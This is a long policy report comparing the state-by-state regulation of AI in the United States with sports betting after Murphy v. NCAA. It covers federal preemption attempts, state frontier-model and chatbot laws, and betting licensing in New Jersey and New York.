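# State AI Laws Compared with the Legalization of Sports Betting

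## How sports betting and AI came to be governed state by state

In the United States, state legislatures make the rules on sports betting and most of the rules on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general statute on either, so companies face what is usually called a patchwork of differing state laws. A company that takes bets in New York and New Jersey answers to two regulators under two statutes, and a company that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot nationwide has to check its product against the law of each state where people use it.

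The patchwork of state betting laws dates from May 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalizing sports betting. Since then states have issued licences, raised taxes, argued over data and dealt with match-fixing, and researchers have had time to measure some of the effects. Most state AI law is only two or three years old. If the two fields are similar in the relevant ways, the betting record offers an early look at problems that states have yet to face in regulating AI.

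### Silence, ban and standard

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law, and this displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two kinds. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, with a clause naming the ones it displaces. Courts can also find preemption implied in a federal statute when federal regulation of a field is so complete that it leaves the states no room to regulate (as in nuclear safety), when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, though Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption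 inconsistently.

Without a federal law, there is normally nothing to preempt state law, and states can regulate as they like within the Constitution's other limits. This federal silence roughly describes sports betting since 2018. The federal government collects an excise tax on wagers, which brought in over $375 million in 2024 according to Mack's *Sports Gambling in the Post-Murphy Landscape*, but the states decide who may take bets and on what terms. Congress has legislated only slightly more on AI. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* lists a single major federal statute squarely about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI-made fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The executive branch has been more active than Congress, and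 in 2026 the Trump administration restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

A federal ban on state rules removes them without replacing them. The clearest AI example is a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. A ban for a fixed period is called a moratorium. Hung (2026) stresses that the clause went far beyond ordinary preemption because it would have barred enforcement of state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. The Senate rejected the clause.

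A federal standard supplies rules, which may set a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they cannot exceed. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), the draft would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. It would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place. The SAFE Bet Act of September 2024 would have set a federal standard for sports betting by prohibiting it except in states that satisfied the Department of Justice that their rules met a federal baseline. Mack reports that the bill never got past committee.

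Politicians blur these options. In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation 2026), but the moratorium that Republican senators had backed earlier that year contained no standard. In December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Such an order can discourage legislators and steer lawsuits, but as Loeb & Loeb note, it cannot invalidate a state statute.

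The arguments over federal preemption of state law are much older than AI. Defenders of preemption want uniform rules for national businesses and prefer the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value policy experiments by states and think voters can more easily hold state legislators accountable. They also point to state courts, where injured people can sue over harms that no regulator foresaw.

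### How legal betting spread

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992, or PASPA, banned sports betting except the kinds that state law already allowed, and it set no rules for how to run a sportsbook. The exception covered four states, Delaware, Montana, Nevada and Oregon, and legislatures elsewhere could not legalize betting. The Supreme Court struck down PASPA in *Murphy v. NCAA* because Congress may not dictate what state legislatures enact or repeal, and Congress did not replace the law. By early 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia had legalized sports betting, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The eleven states without it, as listed in USAFacts' *How much revenue does sports betting generate?*, include the two most populous, California and Texas.

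The spread of legal sports betting has nearly stopped. *Legislative Lookback* (Dorson, 2026) puts the number of legal states at 40 and reports that 2025 was the first year since the ruling in which no state legalized betting. Missouri's launch that December was the first in any state in 18 months. Most of the remaining changes extend legal betting from counters to phones. In 2026 Wisconsin became the 33rd state to allow online betting, Newsday reported, but nobody there can bet online until the state has negotiated new agreements with Native American tribes.

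An operator is a company that takes bets under a state licence. Handle is the total amount wagered, and hold is the share of it that the operator keeps after paying winners. Handle reached $166.94 billion in 2025, up 11.3 percent from 2024, according to American Gaming Association figures in Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. Operators' revenue rose twice as fast, to $16.89 billion, and tax receipts rose faster still, to $3.71 billion. The association is the industry's trade group, and its revenue figure excludes tribal sportsbooks, including all mobile betting in Florida, so the total market is larger. For 2024, Mack gives a handle of nearly $150 billion, revenue of more than $14.2 billion and about $2.9 billion in state and local tax.

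Revenue grew faster than the total amount bet (the handle) because operators kept a larger share of it. That share, called the hold, rose from 6.9 percent in 2019 to about 10 percent in 2025. Part of the latest rise was luck, since football results in 2024 had favoured bettors and lowered that year's hold. Operators have also promoted parlays, which pay only if every one of several predictions comes true, and have cut back on promotional offers. With no new states to enter, they now earn more from existing betting. In the first quarter of 2026, handle fell by about 2 percent, the first quarterly decline on record.

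Kansas's 2022 statute is a fair example of a state sports betting law. It put the state lottery in charge and let the casino managers under contract with the lottery take bets at their premises and through up to three online platforms each. The law bars anyone under 21 from betting. It forbids managers to extend credit to bettors and requires them to block customers who ask to be blocked and to use reasonable methods to keep athletes, coaches and referees from placing certain bets. The act also makes sports bribery and the misuse of inside information crimes. The state takes 10 percent of betting revenue, which in the 2025 fiscal year came to $17.5 million on $2.67 billion in settled wagers. New York taxes online betting revenue at 51 percent, and the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Summary of State and Local Tax Revenue Shows Nationwide Surge* (2025) records that the state regularly collects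 over $200 million a quarter.

### State AI law at the end of 2026

State legislatures have taken up AI faster than they took up sports betting, and through many more separate bills. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state lawmaking, counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025. In June 2026, Goodwin reported that more than 1,500 bills were under consideration that year.

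Counts of state AI laws enacted in 2026 vary by source and date. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, found 109 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. The final figure for 2026 will be higher because California had not yet enacted any of its expected laws. Twenty-nine states had enacted at least one AI law by July, down from 39 a year earlier. Federal pressure may explain some of the decline, but Brennen found no obvious difference between the states with new laws and those without, either in party or in the federal broadband money at stake.

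These totals overstate how much of the AI business the states regulate. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require. Of these, 67 cover deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) and mostly punish the person who makes or spreads the fake. Another 27 impose no duties (they set up study groups, for instance), and 22 bind only public bodies. The other 28, about a fifth, place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

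State AI legislation in 2026 focused most on chatbots. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship, and had enacted 14 by July. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed these laws, and Democrats controlled six. Most of the laws build on two from 2025, in California and New York, and require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Oregon's law also requires operators to remind young users at least every three hours to take a break.

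A much smaller group of laws applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027 and also requires outside audits from 2028.

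The Colorado AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, insurance or medical care. It never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on notices and consumer rights, which starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Texas's TRAIGA, in force since January 1, 2026, also began as a broad bill. MultiState found that the final version puts most of its duties on public agencies but keeps some transparency rules for private companies that use AI.

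California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law, but the two differ in which tools and organizations they cover. Suppose software ranks job applicants, and a manager who understands the ranking weighs it with other information and has the authority to overrule it. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules would not apply to this tool because they cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law would apply if the ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets the job. Colorado's law also covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's rules cover only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds.

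### Opposite starting points

An operator can take sports bets in a state only after the state passes a statute that exempts them from its general ban on gambling, and the operator then needs a licence or contract under that statute. AI is legal unless a state restricts it, so a developer can release a chatbot in Ohio without the state's approval, although general laws on fraud, discrimination and injury still apply.

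Inaction by a state legislature therefore has opposite results for betting and AI. Texans have no state-licensed sportsbook unless their legislature passes a betting bill, but residents of a state with no AI law use the same AI as everyone else. A federal ban on state legislation likewise affects the two differently. PASPA kept sports betting prohibited because states could not permit it, whereas the AI moratorium would have left people free to use AI by preventing states from restricting it.

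The starting point also affects what companies and legislators want from each other. Betting companies needed state laws to have a market, and they accepted taxes and supervision in return. Legislators gained revenue. AI developers already have their market, so a new state law can add to their duties but seldom gives them access to anything new, and it brings the state no income comparable to a betting tax. Developers do not oppose every such law, however. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* records that OpenAI, which had fought similar bills before, endorsed the Illinois bill and described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Betting has no real equivalent, since a licence from New York gives an operator no right to take bets in Texas.

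This report compares state AI laws with betting episodes that have recognizable counterparts in AI law. Four of the episodes concern parts of a state system: licensing, data-sharing, integrity monitoring (the search for signs of match-fixing) and lobbying. The *Murphy* ruling and the dispute over prediction markets (exchanges that offer contracts on games even where betting is illegal) concern the federal government's power to upset state arrangements. The report also compares Illinois's changes to its betting taxes with Colorado's retreat from its AI Act, and it takes its evidence on harm from studies of bettors and their households. Selecting cases for their likeness to AI law biases the comparison toward similarities, and the first difference to weigh against that bias is that the two fields had opposite starting points.

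## Murphy v. NCAA and the attempts to bar state AI laws

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down PASPA and explained what a federal statute must do to displace state law. A federal ban on state AI laws, such as the moratorium that the House of Representatives approved in 2025, would have to meet the same requirements.

### What PASPA forbade

Legal gambling had been spreading for decades before Congress acted. New Jersey allowed betting on horse races during the Depression, started a lottery in 1970 and approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976. By the 1990s sports betting looked likely to be legalized next, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The professional leagues and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most college sports, opposed legalization. Gamblers had corrupted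 games before, and Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey, a former basketball star, argued that sports needed a federal law to protect their integrity. He sponsored the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA), which Congress passed over the Justice Department's opposition.

PASPA contained two main prohibitions. States could not "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports, and private parties could not sponsor, operate, advertise or promote it under the authority of a state law. Congress did not make sports betting a federal crime, but it let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue to stop violations. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to cost the federal government nothing. States would go on enforcing their own gambling bans at their own expense.

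Besides exempting states that already had some sports betting, PASPA gave New Jersey one year to legalize it in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so in that time.

### New Jersey's two laws

By 2011 Atlantic City faced stiff competition from casinos elsewhere, and New Jersey's voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature authorize sports betting, which it did in 2012. The NCAA and the major professional leagues sued the governor and other officials under PASPA.

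New Jersey answered that PASPA violated the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states to pass, keep or enforce laws. The Supreme Court had developed the rule in two cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992) it struck down a federal law that made states either take ownership of low-level radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) it struck down a requirement that state and local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

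The leagues replied that those laws had required states to act, whereas PASPA only barred them from certain actions. A divided panel of the federal appeals court agreed in 2013. The panel also thought that PASPA left states free to repeal their bans on betting, since a state does not authorize everything it fails to prohibit. The federal government took the same view when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, writing that New Jersey could repeal its prohibitions "in whole or in part." The Court declined the case in 2014.

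New Jersey then tried a partial repeal, passing a 2014 law that lifted the state's ban on sports betting only for people aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The ban still covered betting on games involving New Jersey college teams and on college games played in the state. The same plaintiffs sued and won again. In 2016 the full appeals court held that such a selective repeal amounted to an authorization because it steered betting to chosen places and businesses. The judges declined to say how complete a repeal would have to be to comply with PASPA.

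### The ruling and the votes

On May 14, 2018, the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the opinion that PASPA forbade states to repeal their bans on sports betting, in full or in part. Nearly every state had such a ban in 1992, so repealing one gave businesses new authority to take bets. On this reading, Congress had ordered states to keep their bans.

Alito added that PASPA would fail even under the leagues' narrower reading. The Court called the distinction between ordering a legislature to act and ordering it not to act "empty." If Congress had told Nevada to outlaw sports betting and New Jersey to keep it outlawed, the first order would have intruded on state authority no more than the second.

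The opinion gives three reasons for the rule. Dividing power between two levels of government protects individual liberty. Voters can tell whom to blame for a regulation if the government that wanted it also imposed it. Congress is more likely to weigh the costs of a program when it has to pay for enforcement.

Seven justices joined this central holding. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor dissented, but Ginsburg accepted for the sake of argument that the order to the states was invalid. She objected that the Court had also struck down the rest of the statute.

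Lawyers call that second issue severability. When part of a statute is unconstitutional, courts ask whether Congress would have wanted the rest to stand alone. The part that mattered most here was PASPA's ban on private betting businesses. Six justices thought Congress had designed the two bans to work together. They pointed out that the private ban alone would make betting a violation of federal law only in states that had legalized it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had joined the central holding, would have kept the private ban, as would Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. Breyer thought Congress might have intended it as a backup in case the courts struck down the order to the states. New Jersey's victory would then have been "mostly Pyrrhic," he wrote, because the state could have legalized sports betting but no company could lawfully have run it. The betting market that grew after 2018 therefore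 depended on both the 7–2 vote on commandeering and the 6–3 vote on severability.

### The test for valid preemption

The leagues had also defended PASPA as an ordinary case of preemption. The Court rejected this defense and set two requirements for a valid preemption provision.

To preempt state law, a federal provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power, since it is only a rule for deciding which law prevails in a conflict. The provision must also be "best read as one that regulates private actors." The Court based this second requirement on the principle that the Constitution lets Congress govern individuals but not state governments. In the Court's account, all kinds of preemption work the same way. Congress gives private parties a right or places a restriction on them,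 and any state law that conflicts with it gives way.

The wording of a provision does not decide whether it meets the second requirement. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provides that no state may "enact or enforce any law" on airlines' rates, routes or services. Although this is worded like an order to states, the Court treated it as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. The Court similarly interpreted federal immigrant registration law as both requiring immigrants to register with the federal government and giving them a right to be free of any additional state registration rules.

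PASPA's order to the states neither gave anyone a federal right to take bets nor restricted private parties. Only a government could violate that provision, so someone who opened a sportsbook would not have violated it, with or without the state's permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private actors directly.

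### Would the AI moratorium have passed?

The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill looked much like PASPA because it too imposed a prohibition on states. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recounts how the moratorium's supporters repeatedly changed it to win votes. They renamed it a "temporary pause," shortened it from ten years to five, added exceptions (including one for laws that treat AI the same as everything else) and tied it to federal broadband funding. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

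The ten-year version would almost certainly have met the first requirement. It covered AI that had "entered into interstate commerce," and companies build models in one state and sell access to them in all the others.

The second requirement is harder to meet because the provision was directed only at states and localities. No AI company could have violated it, and it gave companies no federal rule to follow. Hung argues that excluding the states so broadly strained the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to Congress. On this argument, Congress would have repeated PASPA's mistake of telling state governments what to do without regulating anyone else.

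The reply relies on the Court's treatment of the 1978 airline law. A company facing penalties under a state AI statute could have cited the moratorium, much as an airline can cite the 1978 law against a state rule on fares. Congress would in effect have given AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules that single out AI. PASPA cannot be read this way, because it gave betting companies no such freedom and instead stopped states from lifting restrictions on them.

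The comparison with airlines is imperfect. Bullock notes that when Congress deregulated fares and routes, both levels of government had regulated air travel for decades and Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. The 1978 act also displaced only a narrow set of state laws, and states kept their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and even the licensing of pilots. Bullock mainly objects that the AI moratorium was too broad and came too early, which is a reason to vote against it but does not make it unconstitutional under *Murphy*.

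State laws on the government's own use of AI present a more difficult problem. If a state tells its welfare agency not to deny benefits based on an algorithm alone, a federal ban on enforcing that law would interfere with how the state runs the agency. It is also hard to identify a private party whose rights the ban would protect. The moratorium's defenders could say that it protected companies that sell software to the agency, but nobody has a general right to a government's business.

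For laws that regulate companies, the reply seems stronger than the objection. The test in *Murphy* is whether a provision gives rights to private parties or imposes restrictions on them, and Congress does not have to write a detailed code to meet it. Two of the Court's reasons for the anti-commandeering rule also apply less clearly, because the moratorium would not have made states pay to enforce a federal program or keep unwanted restrictions on their residents. Voters might still have blamed state legislators for harms that the legislators could no longer address. No court has ruled on the AI moratorium, however, and a challenger would have had a serious argument. Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that companies may develop and sell AI free of state AI rules.

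### The version tied to broadband money

The later version of the moratorium would have applied to states that accepted new funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. A condition on a federal grant raises a different constitutional issue, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law.

The leading case on conditions attached to federal funding is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of federal highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress could use the money to encourage a higher drinking age even if it could not order the states to adopt one. Such a condition must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the federal program and must not coerce the states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress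 had coerced states by threatening to take away existing Medicaid funds from those that refused to expand the program.

A moratorium designed as a grant condition would therefore not need to meet *Murphy*'s requirement that a preemption law regulate private actors. A court would ask how AI regulation relates to broadband and how much a state would lose by refusing the condition. A condition on new money is easier to defend than a threat to funds the state already relies on.

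A spending condition may avoid the anti-commandeering rule, but it binds only the states that take the money, so it cannot guarantee the national uniformity that supporters of preemption want. California could have turned down the funding and kept its rules on frontier developers, and the largest AI companies would still have had to follow them.

Separately from its spending power, Congress can also make a state's power to regulate depend on whether the state meets federal standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The surface-mining law that the Court upheld in *Hodel* (1981) is an example. Congress regulated coal mining itself and let each state choose between running its own program to federal standards and leaving the job to the federal government. A similar AI law would need federal rules and a federal regulator for the states that declined, and the 2025 moratorium included neither.

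### From the defense bill to the FRONTIER Act

Congressional Republicans tried again on November 20, 2025, seeking to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. They had not published their text when Bullock's essay appeared four days later, so outside lawyers could not yet judge it by *Murphy*'s test. The attempt failed. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, state lawmakers of both parties, parents' groups and unions had opposed the proposal. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in."

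Bullock concluded from these failures that Democratic senators were unlikely to give up state AI laws without getting federal ones in return. Republicans needed at least seven of their votes, because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offered such an exchange. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes its central preemption language, which covers state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development means what a developer does, or directs others to do, before deploying the model. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect generally applicable laws, common-law suits such as negligence claims, or state laws on how people use AI.

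In return, federal law would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue would need a framework and an audit, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Because state attorneys general could choose whether to receive the incident reports and audits, this part of the draft avoids the problem that made the background-check requirement in *Printz* unconstitutional.

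The draft would probably satisfy *Murphy* easily, because it rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce and replaces state duties on AI developers with federal ones. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the federal rules would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue whose models take over 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The ban would cover state laws on the development of any AI model. A smaller company would therefore escape state rules on development without being subject to the new federal ones. For that company, the draft would work like the airline law, and the draft's defenders would again have to rely on a right to be free of state regulation.

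Courts would also have to decide where development ends. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law are the clearest targets because they regulate frontier developers. A law that requires a chatbot to tell users it is not human would probably survive, because it governs how the company offers the product. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the line less clear when a law requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. A state rule against chatbots that encourage self-harm might be written to cover only the finished product, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

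The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The research institute LawAI opposed the draft as written but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

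On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to the development and deployment of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," which points to Congress's commerce power. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes a system in which duties vary with the developer's size. The sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments so that states do not create a patchwork. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy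 and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

### What Congress did about betting

The Court said in *Murphy* that Congress could regulate sports betting directly, but that if it chose not to, each state was free to act on its own. Two bills show how Congress might have used its power to regulate directly.

Senators Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the Sports Wagering Market Integrity Act in December 2018. It would have banned sports betting except under state programs that the Justice Department had approved. States would have had to meet federal standards, such as those on age limits and consumer protection, and operators would have had to use official league data to settle bets through 2024. The bill also proposed a national clearinghouse for information on suspicious betting. Hatch was about to retire, and the bill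 expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

The SAFE Bet Act of 2024, led by Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko, both Democrats, used a similar system of federal approval but focused more on addiction. It would have banned betting advertisements during live games, limited customers to five deposits in 24 hours and stopped operators from using AI to track individual customers' gambling habits.

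Both bills avoided PASPA's defect by applying their prohibition to private operators. If a state had declined to write the required rules, companies could not have taken sports bets there. Under *Hodel*, Congress may offer states that choice, though it may not order them to regulate. States could also have adopted stricter rules than the federal baseline or kept sports betting illegal.

Neither bill came close to passing, and constitutional limits were not the reason. By the time Congress considered the SAFE Bet Act, most states had licensed operators and were collecting taxes from them. A federal approval system would have put those arrangements at risk in many members' home states. In December 2018, only a handful of states had working markets, so Congress had a better chance to set national standards before states and companies came to depend on their own.

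### The AI bills and the 2026 midterms

Congress has considered far more legislation on AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major proposals on chatbots alone and describes Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as an attempt at a broad national framework. Few of these bills have become law. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

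Some federal AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems. Like the two betting bills, it would set minimum protections that states could exceed. The June draft would stop states from adding their own rules on AI development but leave them free to go further on other subjects. A company that mainly wants one set of training and testing rules might accept that compromise, but it would do much less for a company mainly concerned about state laws on chatbots or hiring.

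The November midterms changed who will decide between these approaches. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee. Republicans will also no longer be able to put a moratorium into a party-line budget bill, as they tried to do in 2025.

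A bill that combines federal duties with limited preemption could still pass, since Trahan and two other Democrats backed the June draft. But the House Democratic Commission's opposition shows that the party disagrees on how much state law to preempt. Democrats may also be more willing to hold a hearing on a successor to the SAFE Bet Act, although it would meet the same resistance from states with established betting markets. Any of these bills would need Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump has asked for a single federal standard on AI, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would not provide one.

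## Licensing: New Jersey and New York

Each state sets its own price and conditions for operators to enter its market. New Jersey allows many operators and taxes them moderately. New York chose a small group by competitive bidding and taxes their revenue at 51 percent.

### Entering New Jersey

A betting company needs a local partner to open in New Jersey. Under the New Jersey Permanent Statutes' *Issuance, Renewal of Sports Wagering Licenses* (2023), only casinos and racetracks hold the main sports betting licence. Each may run an online sportsbook itself or let outside companies do so on its behalf, with a limit of three brands. The state's Division of Gaming Enforcement must approve the terms. *Who's Getting the Money?*, by Glaum and Yeoman, two officials of the division, gives FanDuel and DraftKings, the two largest US operators, as examples of outside companies that pay a fee for this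 access.

The outside company also needs its own licence as a supplier to the casino industry. It pays by the hour for investigators to examine the company and the people who own and run it. Under New Jersey's fee rules, the casino or racetrack pays $100,000 for its first sports betting licence and a $250,000 retainer toward the cost of regulation. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Individual license or registration* also requires employees directly involved in betting to be licensed or registered.

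The software then goes through testing. New Jersey's division can examine new betting software itself, again charging by the hour, while many other states rely on private laboratories. One of the largest is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). A company that wants GLI's certificate gives the lab documentation, access to its source code and a test copy of its live system, according to a GLI draft standard (2026).

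The New Jersey Administrative Code's *General requirements for sports pools and online sports pools* also requires operators to confirm that a bettor is physically in the state before accepting an online bet. Location software typically compares several signals from a phone or computer, such as GPS, nearby Wi-Fi networks and the internet address, and looks for programs that disguise them. Because people move, operators have to repeat the check. Massachusetts rules require a new one after 20 minutes, or after five minutes if the bettor is within a mile of the border. A change in the device's internet address also triggers a check before the next bet.

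No online sportsbook may open to the public in New Jersey until the division approves it, although the operator may take test bets first. The operator's partner must also have opened a betting lounge on its premises or be building one. An independent specialist assesses the system's security before the launch and every year afterwards. The operator chooses the specialist, but the division must approve the choice and the scope of the work. The division also receives the full report and the operator's response to the findings. Each month the operator must show the division that it holds enough cash to pay outstanding winnings and cover open bets.

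### New York's auction

New York's statute, the New York State Senate's *Mobile sports wagering* (2021), contains many similar safeguards but required companies to compete to enter the market. The state gaming commission had to invite bids from platform providers, the companies whose systems would run the betting. It had to license the two highest-scoring bidders and could add more, as long as at least four operators ended up in the market. Each winning provider paid a one-time fee of $25 million for a licence of up to ten years, and all had to accept the same tax rate.

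The commission gave bidders three points for offering the state 12.5 to 30 percent of revenue and 20 points for offering 50 percent, according to iGaming Capital. Bidders named different rates for different numbers of operators, since a company can afford to give up a larger share of its revenue if it has fewer competitors. Legal Sports Report's *Who Bid Top Tax Rate For A Mobile NY Sports Betting License?* lists the resulting rates, which fell from 64 percent with four or five operators to 51 percent with nine, 50 percent with 10 to 12, and 35 percent with 13 or more. Bidders had to match these rates or drop out.

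The commission approved nine operators at a 51 percent tax rate. It could have approved twelve at 50 percent, so the state gave up some competition for very little extra tax. The auction did raise money. Fox Business' *New York State gambling regulators approve nine mobile sports betting operators* reported an official estimate that mobile betting would eventually bring in about $482 million a year. In the first four months of the fiscal year that began in April 2026, the state collected $397.5 million from the eight operators then in the market, according to Dorson's *July* (2026).

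### What each state takes from $100 million

An operator with $100 million in online betting revenue in each state, after paying winners, would owe $51 million in tax in New York and, leaving aside smaller charges, $19.75 million in New Jersey. Until 2025 it would have owed New Jersey $13 million. Grady's *New Jersey Gaming Tax Increases* explains that the legislature raised the rate that year from 13 percent to 19.75 percent. The operator would keep $49 million in New York and $80.25 million in New Jersey. From that it must pay for staff, technology and advertising, and in New Jersey usually its partner's fee.

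The gap can be wider in practice because New York does not let operators deduct free bets and other promotions from taxable revenue, as Legal Sports Report noted in the market's first months. If $20 million of the $100 million came from credit the operator had given customers, the operator received only $80 million in real money, and the $51 million tax is about 64 percent of that. Pennsylvania, which allows the deduction and has a 36 percent rate, would tax only the $80 million and collect $28.8 million.

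These rates show how much bargaining power a large state has over companies that need its permission to operate there, a power it lacks over AI developers.

### A common standard without Congress

Taxes and licence numbers differ widely between states, but much of the technical regulation is similar. In August 2018, twelve weeks after the *Murphy* ruling, GLI (2018) published GLI-33, a standard for betting systems, and made it free for anyone to use. The West Virginia Lottery and several tribal regulators were among the first to adopt or endorse it. A regulator with no experience of sports betting could adopt the whole document and change only the parts it disagreed with.

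Massachusetts shortened GLI-33's interval between location checks from 30 minutes to 20, added a stricter rule for bettors near the border, and required an approved laboratory to certify the location service. An operator that already meets GLI-33 can enter a state that modifies the standard this way by adjusting its system instead of designing a new one. Laboratories and location firms that have done the work elsewhere also have an advantage, which helps explain why the same few companies operate across the country.

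GLI has revised the standard as the industry has changed. The 2019 version separated the technical requirements that a laboratory can test from the procedures that auditors check at the operator's premises (GLI, 2019). On June 30, 2026, GLI released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft would require customers to prove their identity in more than one way when they open an account, though regulators could approve other methods or timing (GLI, 2026). If enough regulators adopt the new version, the rule will apply almost nationwide without a vote in Congress.

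GLI both writes the standard and sells certification against it, so a stricter or more complicated standard could bring it more business. Regulators limit this risk by deciding which parts of the standard to adopt, but a small agency that depends on GLI's expertise may find those parts hard to judge.

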